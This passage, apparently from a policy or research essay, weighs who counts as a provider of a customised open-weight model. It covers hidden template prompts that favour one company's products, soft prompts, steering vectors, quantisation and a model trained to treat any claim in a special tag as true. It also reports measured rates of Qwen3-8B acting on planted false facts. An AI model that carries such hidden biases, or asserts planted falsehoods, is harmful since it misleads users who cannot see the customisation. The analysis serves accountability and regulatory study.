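A default prompt in a chat template is as shallow as any other prompt, but it reaches people the same way a fine-tune does. Someone could download a model with its original weights and never open the template that tells it to favour one company's products. The argument from distribution therefore supports a prominent notice, though the arguments from depth and equivalence would not require one. If the uploader also gives the repository its own brand name, it could count as a provider under Hacker and Holweg's argument about branding, even if the weights are unchanged.

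Soft prompts are harder to judge because there is little evidence about how deeply they affect a model. The main comparisons covered text prompts, model edits, steering vectors and fine-tuning, but not soft prompts. A rule meant to address hidden behaviour should group soft prompts with adapters. Both soft prompts and unmerged adapters belong with text prompts if the concern is behaviour that remains after someone removes an added file.

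Steered personas withstood challenges well on some models and poorly on others, so a rule based on persona depth would need a separate test for each model. It is clearer that a rule shouldn't distinguish between adding the steering vector at run time and saving it as a bias, because the two are equivalent.

Counting changed weights can be misleading. Quantising an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changes nearly all of its weights, usually with little effect on ordinary answers. Saving a steering vector as a bias may change only 4,096 numbers and yet give the model a new personality. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest quantising several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how much each capability profile changes. The results would help to set a sensible exemption, though refusals would need to be tested separately.

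The model trained to believe its prompt is the hardest case, because two people contribute to the behaviour. One trains the model to accept any claim inside a special tag, and another later writes a false claim there. Even 500,000 training documents of 500 tokens would take only one twenty-thousandth of the compute needed to make the first person a provider of a modified 8-billion-parameter model. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on a false fact without citing the prompt. The two zeros below are assumptions, since neither model had any reason to assert a fact that nobody had given it:

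```
                                   no false fact      false fact in the tag
original model                       about 0%                  9%
after training on 10,000 facts       about 0%                 86%
```

Hacker and Holweg suggest that if the original model behaves properly under standard tests, the fault probably lies with the customisation. In this case, replacing the trained model with the original lowers the rate from 86% to 9%, which points to the person who trained it. But deleting the false fact from the prompt lowers the rate to about zero, which points to the person who wrote the prompt.
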